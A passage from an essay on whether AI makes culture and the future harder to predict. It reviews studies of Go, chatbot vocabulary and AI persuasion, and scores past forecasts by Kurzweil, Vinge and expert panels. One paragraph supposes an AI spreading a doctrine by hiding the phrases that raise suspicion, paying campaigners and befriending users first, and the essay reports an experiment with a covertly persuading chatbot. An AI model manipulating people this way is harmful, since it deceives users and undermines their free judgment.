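Downloading a free song is a much smaller decision than marrying or changing religion, so these results may not apply fully to more serious customs. But people also look at what others are doing before they join a church or a political party. In all eight worlds of both experiments, social influence concentrated downloads on the most popular songs, so a forecaster could still have predicted a few big hits without knowing which songs they would be.

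The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested predictions about more important matters, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each major party, and racial bias. In its first tournament, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of American data on up to twelve such measures and predicted their monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. The organizers compared these forecasts with three simple methods: the historical average, a random drift like those in the past, and a straight line through past data.

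The social scientists were clearly more accurate than all three methods on only one of twelve measures. On eight, they did no better than a sample of 802 members of the public. In a second tournament six months later, 120 teams worked with newer data and beat all three methods on five measures, but their errors on political polarization were about twice as large as those of a straight-line projection. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, so luck probably explains some of the early successes.

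The pandemic made 2020 an unusually hard year to forecast, but the results still suggest that experts on society predict attitudes little better than someone who assumes they will continue roughly as before. Much of what forecasters could predict in these experiments came from that assumption and from the shared tastes that kept the best songs from failing. Picking next year's hit from a list of unknown songs is already so hard that AI could hardly make it harder. But AI could make other forecasts far less reliable by speeding up changes in attitudes or by changing shared tastes.

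### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go is a clear example of a slow-moving tradition that AI disrupted. Professional players learn openings and rules of thumb from one another and keep detailed records of their games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four of five games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo would have chosen.

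The quality of human play barely improved from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. After 2016 and 2017, players also tended to make novel moves earlier in the game. The study counted a move as novel if it was the first in a game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in its records contained. Before superhuman programs, novel moves scored 0.61 lower on the study's quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward they scored only 0.09 lower.

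Players learned from the programs and used what they learned to invent new moves, rather than simply memorizing the programs' moves. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining 60 percent improved as well. Play also improved between the 21st and 50th moves, although 99 percent of games had left all recorded sequences by the 21st. Brinkmann and colleagues note that some of the players' new moves differed from both earlier human play and AlphaGo's.

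Anyone who extended the flat trend in 2015 would have been badly wrong within a few years. A forecaster who thought about the players might have done better, because professionals study stronger opponents and had an obvious reason to study AI. That forecaster could have predicted that play would improve, but not which moves would improve it. AI changed how the professionals played, while the rules and aim of the game stayed the same.

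Whether ideas from machines last seems to depend partly on whether people can tell that they work, as Go players can when a new idea helps them win. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes a 2022 experiment in which people copied an unintuitive but better solution found by AI, but later learners dropped it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports that groups of people do keep such strategies under certain conditions. For example, the strategies must be easy enough to learn and pass on, and people must be able to see that they are better.

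There is no objective measure of whether one hymn or wedding custom is better than another. Machine-made ideas about them would have to spread by fashion, authority or persuasion, and the music experiment suggests that fashion is hard to predict. The evidence from Go therefore applies best to parts of culture with a clear measure of success, such as engineering and perhaps medicine.

### Words people picked up from chatbots

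Vocabulary is a good test of whether people copy AI even without a reward, because saying "delve" instead of "explore" has no obvious advantage. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did, and the word soon became common in scientific papers, but writers may have pasted it in from ChatGPT. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 737,083 hours of podcast conversation that they had screened for unscripted speech to rule this out.

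For each word that ChatGPT favored, the researchers estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT, based on other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The figures for "delve" show how far its actual use was above or below that estimate.

| Podcast topic | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
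| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, and "delve" never caught on in sports podcasts. But "delve" was not the only word to spread. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most strongly, 28 became more common after its release, and some, including "boast" and "meticulous," stayed more common.

The same researchers ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup." After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. This is good evidence that people pick up words from a chatbot, but the experiment covers only minutes, and people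 pick up words from human partners too.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker pattern. It compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of the 20 chatbot-favored words that came up, 14 became more common, but only five of those increases were statistically significant. "Crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. Synonyms of the favored words showed no overall trend. Anderson and colleagues left open whether AI caused the shift or the words were already becoming more common. Yakura and colleagues have better evidence on this point because their comparison accounts for earlier trends.

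After its rise, the use of "delve" began to fall around the time that OpenAI released a newer model for free and the public was learning to recognize the word as a sign of chatbot text. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a description of language change as an "invisible-hand process," in which many people's deliberate choices about what to say add up to a result that nobody intended. AI text now also influences those choices, and people react to it. A forecaster who extended the 2023 trend to 2025 would have got even the direction of change wrong. But slang has always gone in and out of fashion, so this error would not have been unique to AI.

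### Whether AI makes writing more alike

There are good reasons to expect AI to make culture more uniform. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out that large models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare ones. Brinkmann and colleagues describe model collapse, a feedback loop in which models trained repeatedly on machine-made text produce an increasingly narrow range of outputs. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) calls automation's wider tendency to make products alike "mechanised convergence", and warns that it would slow the creation of new ideas.

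Evidence of convergence so far comes mostly from word counts. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) had GPT-4.1 continue texts written by people, then compared its continuations with matched human text to find the words it overused in each language. Those words became more common in real news writing, while a matched set of other words did not. AI's effect on vocabulary is therefore not confined to English or to scientists.

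Researchers disagree about how much language models have changed scientific writing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks 14,484 common words and finds that slightly more than a thousand, about 7 percent, shifted after the models arrived. Short, plain words such as "good" and "happen" are among those in decline. The study calls the number negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in its data. That comparison understates the effect, because most of those millions must be names, symbols and misspellings.

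*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds a significant change in 13 percent of some 72,000 words. It then checks which of the most changed words also rise or fall when a language model rewrites a paper. Almost all the matches were general words rather than technical terms, so AI seems to have affected the style of scientific papers more than their subjects. These counts don't measure whether the ideas have become more alike, since two scientists who both write "underscore" may still disagree.

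Even if people's ideas did converge, culture would not necessarily become easier to predict. Suppose that n writers each make some choice of style, and that σ is the typical variation in one writer's choice from year to year. If the choices of any two writers have a correlation of ρ, the typical variation in the average of all their choices is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 10,000 writers choose independently, the correlation ρ between their choices is 0, and the average varies by only 0.01σ because individual whims cancel out. If a shared model raises ρ to just 0.1, the average varies by about 0.32σ, more than thirty times as much. Kurzweil's comparison of technology with a gas relies on the same canceling, which a shared influence weakens. Writers' styles would be more alike in any given year, but their common style could change abruptly whenever a company released a new model. Yakura and colleagues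 found, for instance, that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models.

AI could also divide people. Brinkmann and colleagues describe a "Tower of Babel" scenario, in which personalized models confirm each user's existing opinions until people no longer share a view of the world. Farrell and colleagues also leave open whether large models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. If specialists cannot yet say which will happen, that somewhat supports the weak claim. But Farrell and colleagues recall a similar disagreement about markets. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to different ways of living.

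### Songs without listeners and arguments without audiences

AI has changed what people can find on music services far more than what they hear. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of its uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, which partly explains their low share of streams. Still, a forecaster who judged by uploads would have greatly overestimated how much people's listening had changed.

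Political persuasion shows a similar gap between what AI can do and what it has done. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), AI moved people's views about five points more than the debaters and professional canvassers did, across nearly 20,000 conversations. But Tadepalli found no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments.

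One reason may be that people seldom choose to have a chatbot argue with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

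A one-point shift could decide a close election, but it would add little to a forecaster's uncertainty because polls often miss by more than that. A 21-point shift would matter a great deal if campaigns could produce it across a whole electorate and make it last. The researchers doubt they can, because chatbots cannot force people into open debates.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Republicans sponsored most of the ads, and the Democrats won by a landslide. Many polls had predicted this, so an ordinary forecasting method worked even in an election with heavy use of AI. Nobody knows what the result would have been without the ads, and experts warned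 that they might damage trust in the longer run.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that this kind of stability should continue, because most people follow little political news and their opinions are hard to change for long. If so, AI would mostly reinforce existing political habits. The argument is plausible for the next few elections but less useful for forecasting politics in 2066, when people may get their news, jobs and government services in different ways.

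AI's effect on work may matter more to culture than chatbots' arguments do, but there is less evidence about it. Brinkmann and colleagues cite an early estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about a fifth of workers. They also remark that the car did not end people's interest in running as a sport, and the survival of professional Go supports the comparison. But a sport that survives as a pastime may no longer have the same role in people's lives. If most people no longer needed jobs, they might keep the weekend out of habit, or they might forget why it differed from the rest of the week.

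### A participant in culture or a tool for it

How far these findings apply to more advanced AI depends partly on what kind of thing AI is. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines have begun to take part in cultural evolution. Culture changes as ideas are created, copied and selected, and AI now affects all three processes. Image generators combine old ideas into new ones, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommendation systems select what people see and whom they follow.

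Some machines can also produce what Brinkmann and colleagues call "culturally alien" ideas. In the match against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and became superhuman after playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. One of forecasters' main guides is that people usually build on what they already know, and this guide would not apply to a source of ideas that draws nothing from human tradition.

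Yet the historical example that Brinkmann and colleagues give counts against the uniqueness claim. Between 1300 and 1600, they write, Europe acquired gunpowder from China, a faster way of copying texts, and a renewed taste for classical ideals. So new ideas, new means of copying and new standards of choice all arrived within three centuries, without AI. AI might differ in that a single technology would supply all three, and in much less time.

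Farrell and colleagues think it is a mistake to see large models as agents at all. They compare the models to markets, bureaucracies and print, which let people use information that other people have gathered. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model sums up an enormous body of human writing. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

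*LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes Farrell's remark that this perspective "pushes Singularity thinking to one side." His later essay with Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology*, describes AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution," which fits Shalizi's earlier argument that the singularity has already happened. This view directly challenges the uniqueness claim, but it does little to make AI's effects easier to predict. Farrell and colleagues believe that comparing AI with print and markets makes its potential effects look larger, and people predicted the effects of print poorly.

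*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) presents both accounts as warnings against thinking of AI as a humanlike mind. They differ mainly over where new ideas come from. Farrell and colleagues think that people supply the ideas and models rearrange them, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues think that machines can sometimes produce new ones.

Events since 2025 favor Brinkmann and colleagues on this point. Farrell and colleagues wrote that making existing models larger would not turn them into agents. By the fall of 2026, agents built on large models were completing research tasks that take people hours and solving mathematical problems that no one had solved before. No library catalog does such work, but people still chose the problems, and the comparison with a catalog or a market remains accurate for someone using a chatbot to write a letter.

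### Why evidence from tools may not carry over

Nearly all the evidence on AI's cultural effects comes from systems that people use for their own purposes. Farrell and colleagues accept that future systems more like intelligent agents would raise separate questions. If such systems had their own aims, past experience might be a poor guide. Much of the stability in these studies came from people's freedom to ignore the machines, such as by not playing AI songs or by dropping the word "delve" once it embarrassed them.

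An AI that wanted to spread a doctrine would have reasons to work around that freedom. It could stop using phrases that it noticed made people suspicious, pay people to campaign, or make friends with users before raising the subject. The chatbot in the covert experiment did none of this, since it argued only when the policy came up. The 21-point effect of one open conversation suggests how much an AI might gain by getting people to listen, although nobody has shown that such an effect would survive repeated use or opposition from other persuaders.

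AI could also take over choosing among cultural works. In the music experiment, people chose every download, so human taste loosely limited which songs could succeed. Those limits might weaken if AI agents made most of these choices for people, or ran the schools and broadcasters through which people learn what others value. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that if machines learn from machine-made content, selection among such content could even become the main driver of cultural change.

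None of this would automatically make culture harder to predict. A powerful AI with the known goal of preserving present customs could make weddings in 2066 easier to forecast than they are now.

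## How forecasts of AI and its effects have fared

If AI is making the future harder to predict, forecasts should eventually become less accurate. People have been making predictions about AI for decades, and many can now be checked because the dates they gave have passed. Some predict capabilities, such as a model's score on next year's mathematics test. Others predict when a milestone will be reached, such as human-level AI. A smaller number predict social consequences, such as how children will learn or whom people will fall in love with. Someone who has predicted computer speeds accurately may still be wrong about social changes, such as changes in marriage.

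These predictions cannot test the strong claim directly, because superintelligence has not arrived. But if the prediction horizon is gradually getting closer, forecasts should already be becoming less accurate, especially those about social life.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, which gives critics unusually good dated predictions to check. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, taking them in random order and accepting a statement if it had come true by 2011. Later, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results.

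| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

*Assessing Kurzweil* reproduces the fairly strict instructions given to the volunteers who scored the predictions for 2009. They were to accept a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, and to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt. But they did not mark down trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as a success.

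Armstrong and his colleagues thought 42 percent was an impressive score because many of the predictions were quite specific, but they were much less impressed by Kurzweil's judgment of his own record. Reviews he commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 127 out of 147. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and put his accuracy at 7 percent.

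The scores of 94, 42 and 7 percent are based partly on different predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* adds that scorers divide the text into predictions at different points, and that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once.

Kurzweil has relied on the last of these meanings. He predicted that eyeglasses in 2009 would project images into people's eyes. When a blogger said this had not happened, he replied that such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. The journalist John Rennie complains in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that most of the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable." This criticism fits Kurzweil's defenses better than the predictions as he wrote them. The volunteers were undecided in only 11 percent of their assessments and answered "false" or "weakly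 false" in 46 percent, which suggests that most of the predictions were falsifiable and that many were wrong.

It is hard to say how much foresight a score of 42 percent took. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of them accurate, although Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 percent to come true. Their list included both "pervasive business use of computers" and human hibernation. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 which of the hundred they expected, so there is nothing to compare the 45 percent with. Forecasters can also score high by taking few risks. Luu found that the economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect record, mostly because he made very conservative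 predictions.

Kurzweil's score fell from 42 percent at ten years to 24 percent at twenty. If it had fallen by the same proportion in each decade, it would have been about 18 percent at twenty years (0.42 × 0.42). The decline looks more like the gradual loss of foresight that Hanson described than like a sudden limit. But the predictions for 2019 were also bolder, which would have lowered the score even if 2019 had been no harder to foresee than 2009.

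### His devices and his people

Kurzweil was most accurate about the general direction of devices. He was broadly right that people in 2009 would mainly use portable computers much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of 1999. But he was wrong that each person would wear at least a dozen networked computers, some of them in rings and earrings. He was also right that technology would play a larger part in schools, but he expected software to do the teaching while teachers attended mainly to motivation and well-being. The New Atlantis highlights his prediction that cheaper computing would keep the economy expanding, but the United States was in a severe recession for the first half of 2009.

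Kurzweil's two best-rated predictions for 2019 were both about society. He predicted that an underclass would still exist, and that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and privacy would remain a political issue. These predictions were worth making in a decade when many people expected technology to solve such problems, but they mostly required existing problems to continue.

The volunteers unanimously rejected Kurzweil's prediction that people would often prefer virtual touch to physical contact, even with a nearby partner. The prediction depended on a device that did not yet exist and then on a change in people's preferences, so it could fail at either step. Forecasts of social change through technology often depend on both steps, which is one reason to expect them to be less accurate than forecasts of the technology alone.

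Kurzweil also predicted that most teaching and meetings would take place remotely by 2019. They did not, but in 2020 the pandemic suddenly moved many schools and offices to remote work. People had preferred to meet in person even though the technology had been good enough for years. A forecaster who knew exactly how video calls would improve would still have got the date and the reason wrong.

His social prediction that people will perceive feelings in machines, even machines quite unlike themselves, has held up better. Armstrong and colleagues extracted it from the fictional conversations in the book and considered it fairly safe, since people had already attributed feelings to storms, trees and the simple chatbots of the 1960s. More recently, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a three-year survey project, has included forecasts of how many people will use AI for companionship every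 day in 2030.

### Vinge's window and his warning signs

In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period with four years left. He also predicted that the means to create it would exist within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, but the forecast is hard to score because nobody can say whether the chips and training methods of that year amounted to "the means." If a system that most people accept as superhuman appears by 2030, Vinge will have forecast better than most of the experts who thought him rash.

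Vinge was more careful in 1998, when he told Hanson's commenters what signs to watch for. One was that programmers would turn to unpredictable, biology-like methods, as they have with neural networks. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms, but that date was probably too early. He also argued that people would accept unpredictable machines even where lives were at stake, much as they had relied on animals. People in several American cities now ride in taxis that neural networks help to drive.

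Another of his signs was that the most effective research organizations would no longer be badly short of scientists and engineers. This is partly visible in 2026. AI agents at OpenAI finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people give them, but the company's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas.

Vinge's last sign was lasting technological unemployment, as distinct from jobs moving to new sectors. The best evidence for it so far is narrow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects people with up to a year of experience to remain a small share of hires at the fifteen leading technology companies, and some forecasters name AI as a cause. These companies may be hiring more experienced people instead, so this is still far from the general unemployment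 Vinge meant.

Vinge said what these signs would mean if they appeared, without predicting that they would. This is a more modest kind of foresight, and it has held up well. It is also slight evidence against his intuition that the future is unknowable, at least for the years before superintelligence, because in 1998 he identified which developments would matter almost thirty years later.

### Steady trends and sudden scores

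Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A straight-line forecast would have done well over those two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the trend. It beat the previous record by five points, a gain that would have taken about four months at the earlier rate.

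Scores on individual tests have been much more surprising. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version.

A steady improvement in ability can produce a jump like this. Suppose that p is the share of problems a model solves, and that a model's ability shows up in the log-odds of success:

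L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 5 percent gives L = −2.9, and 97.6 percent gives L = 3.7. If L rose at a constant rate over those fourteen months, the score would pass 50 percent after about six months and climb from 10 to 90 percent in about nine months. Although the model's progress would be steady, its score would barely change at first, then rise quickly, then level off.

To predict such a rise, a forecaster has to know how hard the test is for current models and how fast they are improving. The same problem may affect forecasts of social change. Parents may ignore a steadily improving AI tutor for years, then adopt it within two years once it becomes good enough for their children.

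Short-range forecasts of AI capabilities have been reasonably good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The forecasters expected 40 percent on the main FrontierMath set, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. They underestimated progress on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, expecting 60 percent when the result was 72.6 percent. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was also too low, by 20 points.

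### Tournaments and expert panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested forecasts over a slightly longer period. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular threats and some of them superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. Before the event, the participants gave these probabilities to what then happened in AI:

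| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasts missed badly, and the most accurate general forecasters did worst. But the same people erred in the other direction on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Those forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high, which is proportionally at least as poor as the forecasts about AI. The tournament is therefore good evidence that AI progress surprised people, but weak evidence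 that AI is unusual in surprising them.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Social scientists had similar trouble predicting attitudes before chatbots became common. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend line.

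The same organization now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In the spring of 2026 it asked them how long the software tasks would be that AI could complete with 80 percent success, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model could already complete tasks of 3.1 hours.

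### Dates of milestones

Forecasts of dates have a worse record. Armstrong and colleagues found that predictions of when human-level AI would arrive varied widely, showed no sign of converging, and did not differ visibly between experts and other people. They also give an example of how hard it is to choose whom to believe. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly described obstacles that AI researchers had underestimated. But a reader at the time would have had good reason to prefer the plan that leading researchers had written for their 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. That plan proved wildly optimistic. Dreyfus was also overconfident, suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit.

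The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is a recent case of AI progressing faster than forecasters expected. It is one of seven Millennium Problems, each carrying a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Before the result, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had taken part. OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* in September 2026.

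People who foresaw the 2026 proof may still lose points for it. The expert panel forecast whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the institute waits at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20 percent for 2030. Because the proof came in 2026, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no," which will make Mayland's 2 percent look very accurate.

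People also disagreed about what OpenAI had solved. The proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid, and Scientific American reported that some mathematicians might call this a loophole, even though the proof settles the problem as the institute wrote it. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, which largely removes that objection. A simple-sounding milestone such as "AI solves a Millennium problem" turned out to have at least three possible dates.

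"Human-level AI" has many definitions. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. *2025 in AI predictions* points out that this is easy to misread, since it concerns tasks that a laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not discoveries that win the prize. The expert panel's stricter standard requires a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree this has happened before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The middle half of the distribution runs from 2039 to 2065. The Anthropic and panel forecasts are more than twenty years apart partly because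 they describe different events.

### Fast machines and slow institutions

Two works from April 2025 give opposite forecasts of AI's effects. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. In the story, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year, while governments struggle to keep up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects on society to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into useful products and organizations have to change how they work.

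Users of a small online prediction market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, found the scenario's business forecasts more believable than its political ones. At one point, they gave a 70 percent chance to its forecast that the leading company would have $45 billion in revenue in 2026. They gave 45 percent to AI being able to do everything that a computer science degree teaches, and 13 percent to the Chinese government nationalizing AI research. These odds measure users' opinions of the scenario, not its accuracy.

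By late 2026, mathematics had moved at roughly the pace of *AI 2027*, while most of ordinary life looked closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Driverless taxis, for example, provided an estimated 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert on the panel forecast 7.3 percent for 2027. Mayland forecast 2.2 percent, because companies still have to build the cars and win approval city by city. In his view, AI gains abilities faster than they are put to use.

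The comparison suggests that AI's capabilities can advance years ahead of its effects. It also suggests a weakness in the evidence for *AI as Normal Technology*, because effects that arrive quickly after a long delay would look the same in 2026 as effects that always arrive slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at predicting events such as elections. Within a year and a half, this prediction was at risk of proving wrong. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, in September 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals still finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but this lead was far too small to be statistically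 significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

AI could push the prediction horizon further away as well as bring it closer. So far, AI's gains in forecasting have been at short range. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that on one leading test, the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers say that AI still does worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Questions about how a culture will respond to a new technology are usually conditional.

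### Whether disagreement is evidence of unpredictability

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier that year had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, announced that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

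Both had followed the same news, but experts can disagree even about things that are partly predictable, as they did about world politics. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). His later work helped to identify superforecasters. In a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times, they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

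A little algebra shows what disagreement does prove. Suppose two people give probabilities a and b to an event, and the evidence really supports a probability of q. Their average squared error relative to q is

½[(a − q)² + (b − q)²] = ((a + b)/2 − q)² + ((a − b)/2)²

The last term does not depend on q. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of the panel's experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30 percent or less. With a = 0.81 and b = 0.30, the last term is about 0.065. Whatever the evidence supported, experts at those two points had an average error of at least that size. Their disagreement therefore shows that some of them misjudged the evidence, but it does not show how much a better judge could have known.

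Agreement is no guarantee of predictability either. Superforecasters largely agreed in 2022 that an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was very unlikely.

For anyone who has to act, though, disagreement among experts can be almost as bad as unpredictability. Someone who cannot tell which experts are right might average 81 and 30 percent and get 55.5 percent, which is close to even odds. Trusting the people with the best records is the usual remedy, but it does not yet work for long-range questions about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views about risks to humanity by 2100.

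Temperament may explain part of the gap between optimists and pessimists. Fisher and Severini mention that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributed the division to disposition, and his own fears to being "mildly depressed." If he is right, more facts about AI will not quickly resolve the disagreement. Wide disagreement then supports the weak claim in a practical sense, because people lack an agreed method for forecasting AI's effects, but it doesn't support the strong claim or uniqueness.

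The panel's experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24 percent chance that it would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would compare with the rise of humans. They gave the remaining 30 percent to smaller effects. A government could plan with these estimates even though the experts were uncertain. But the estimates concern the size of the change and give almost no information about its direction. A historian could similarly rank electricity and agriculture by importance without mentioning any custom that either one changed.

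### A fair test

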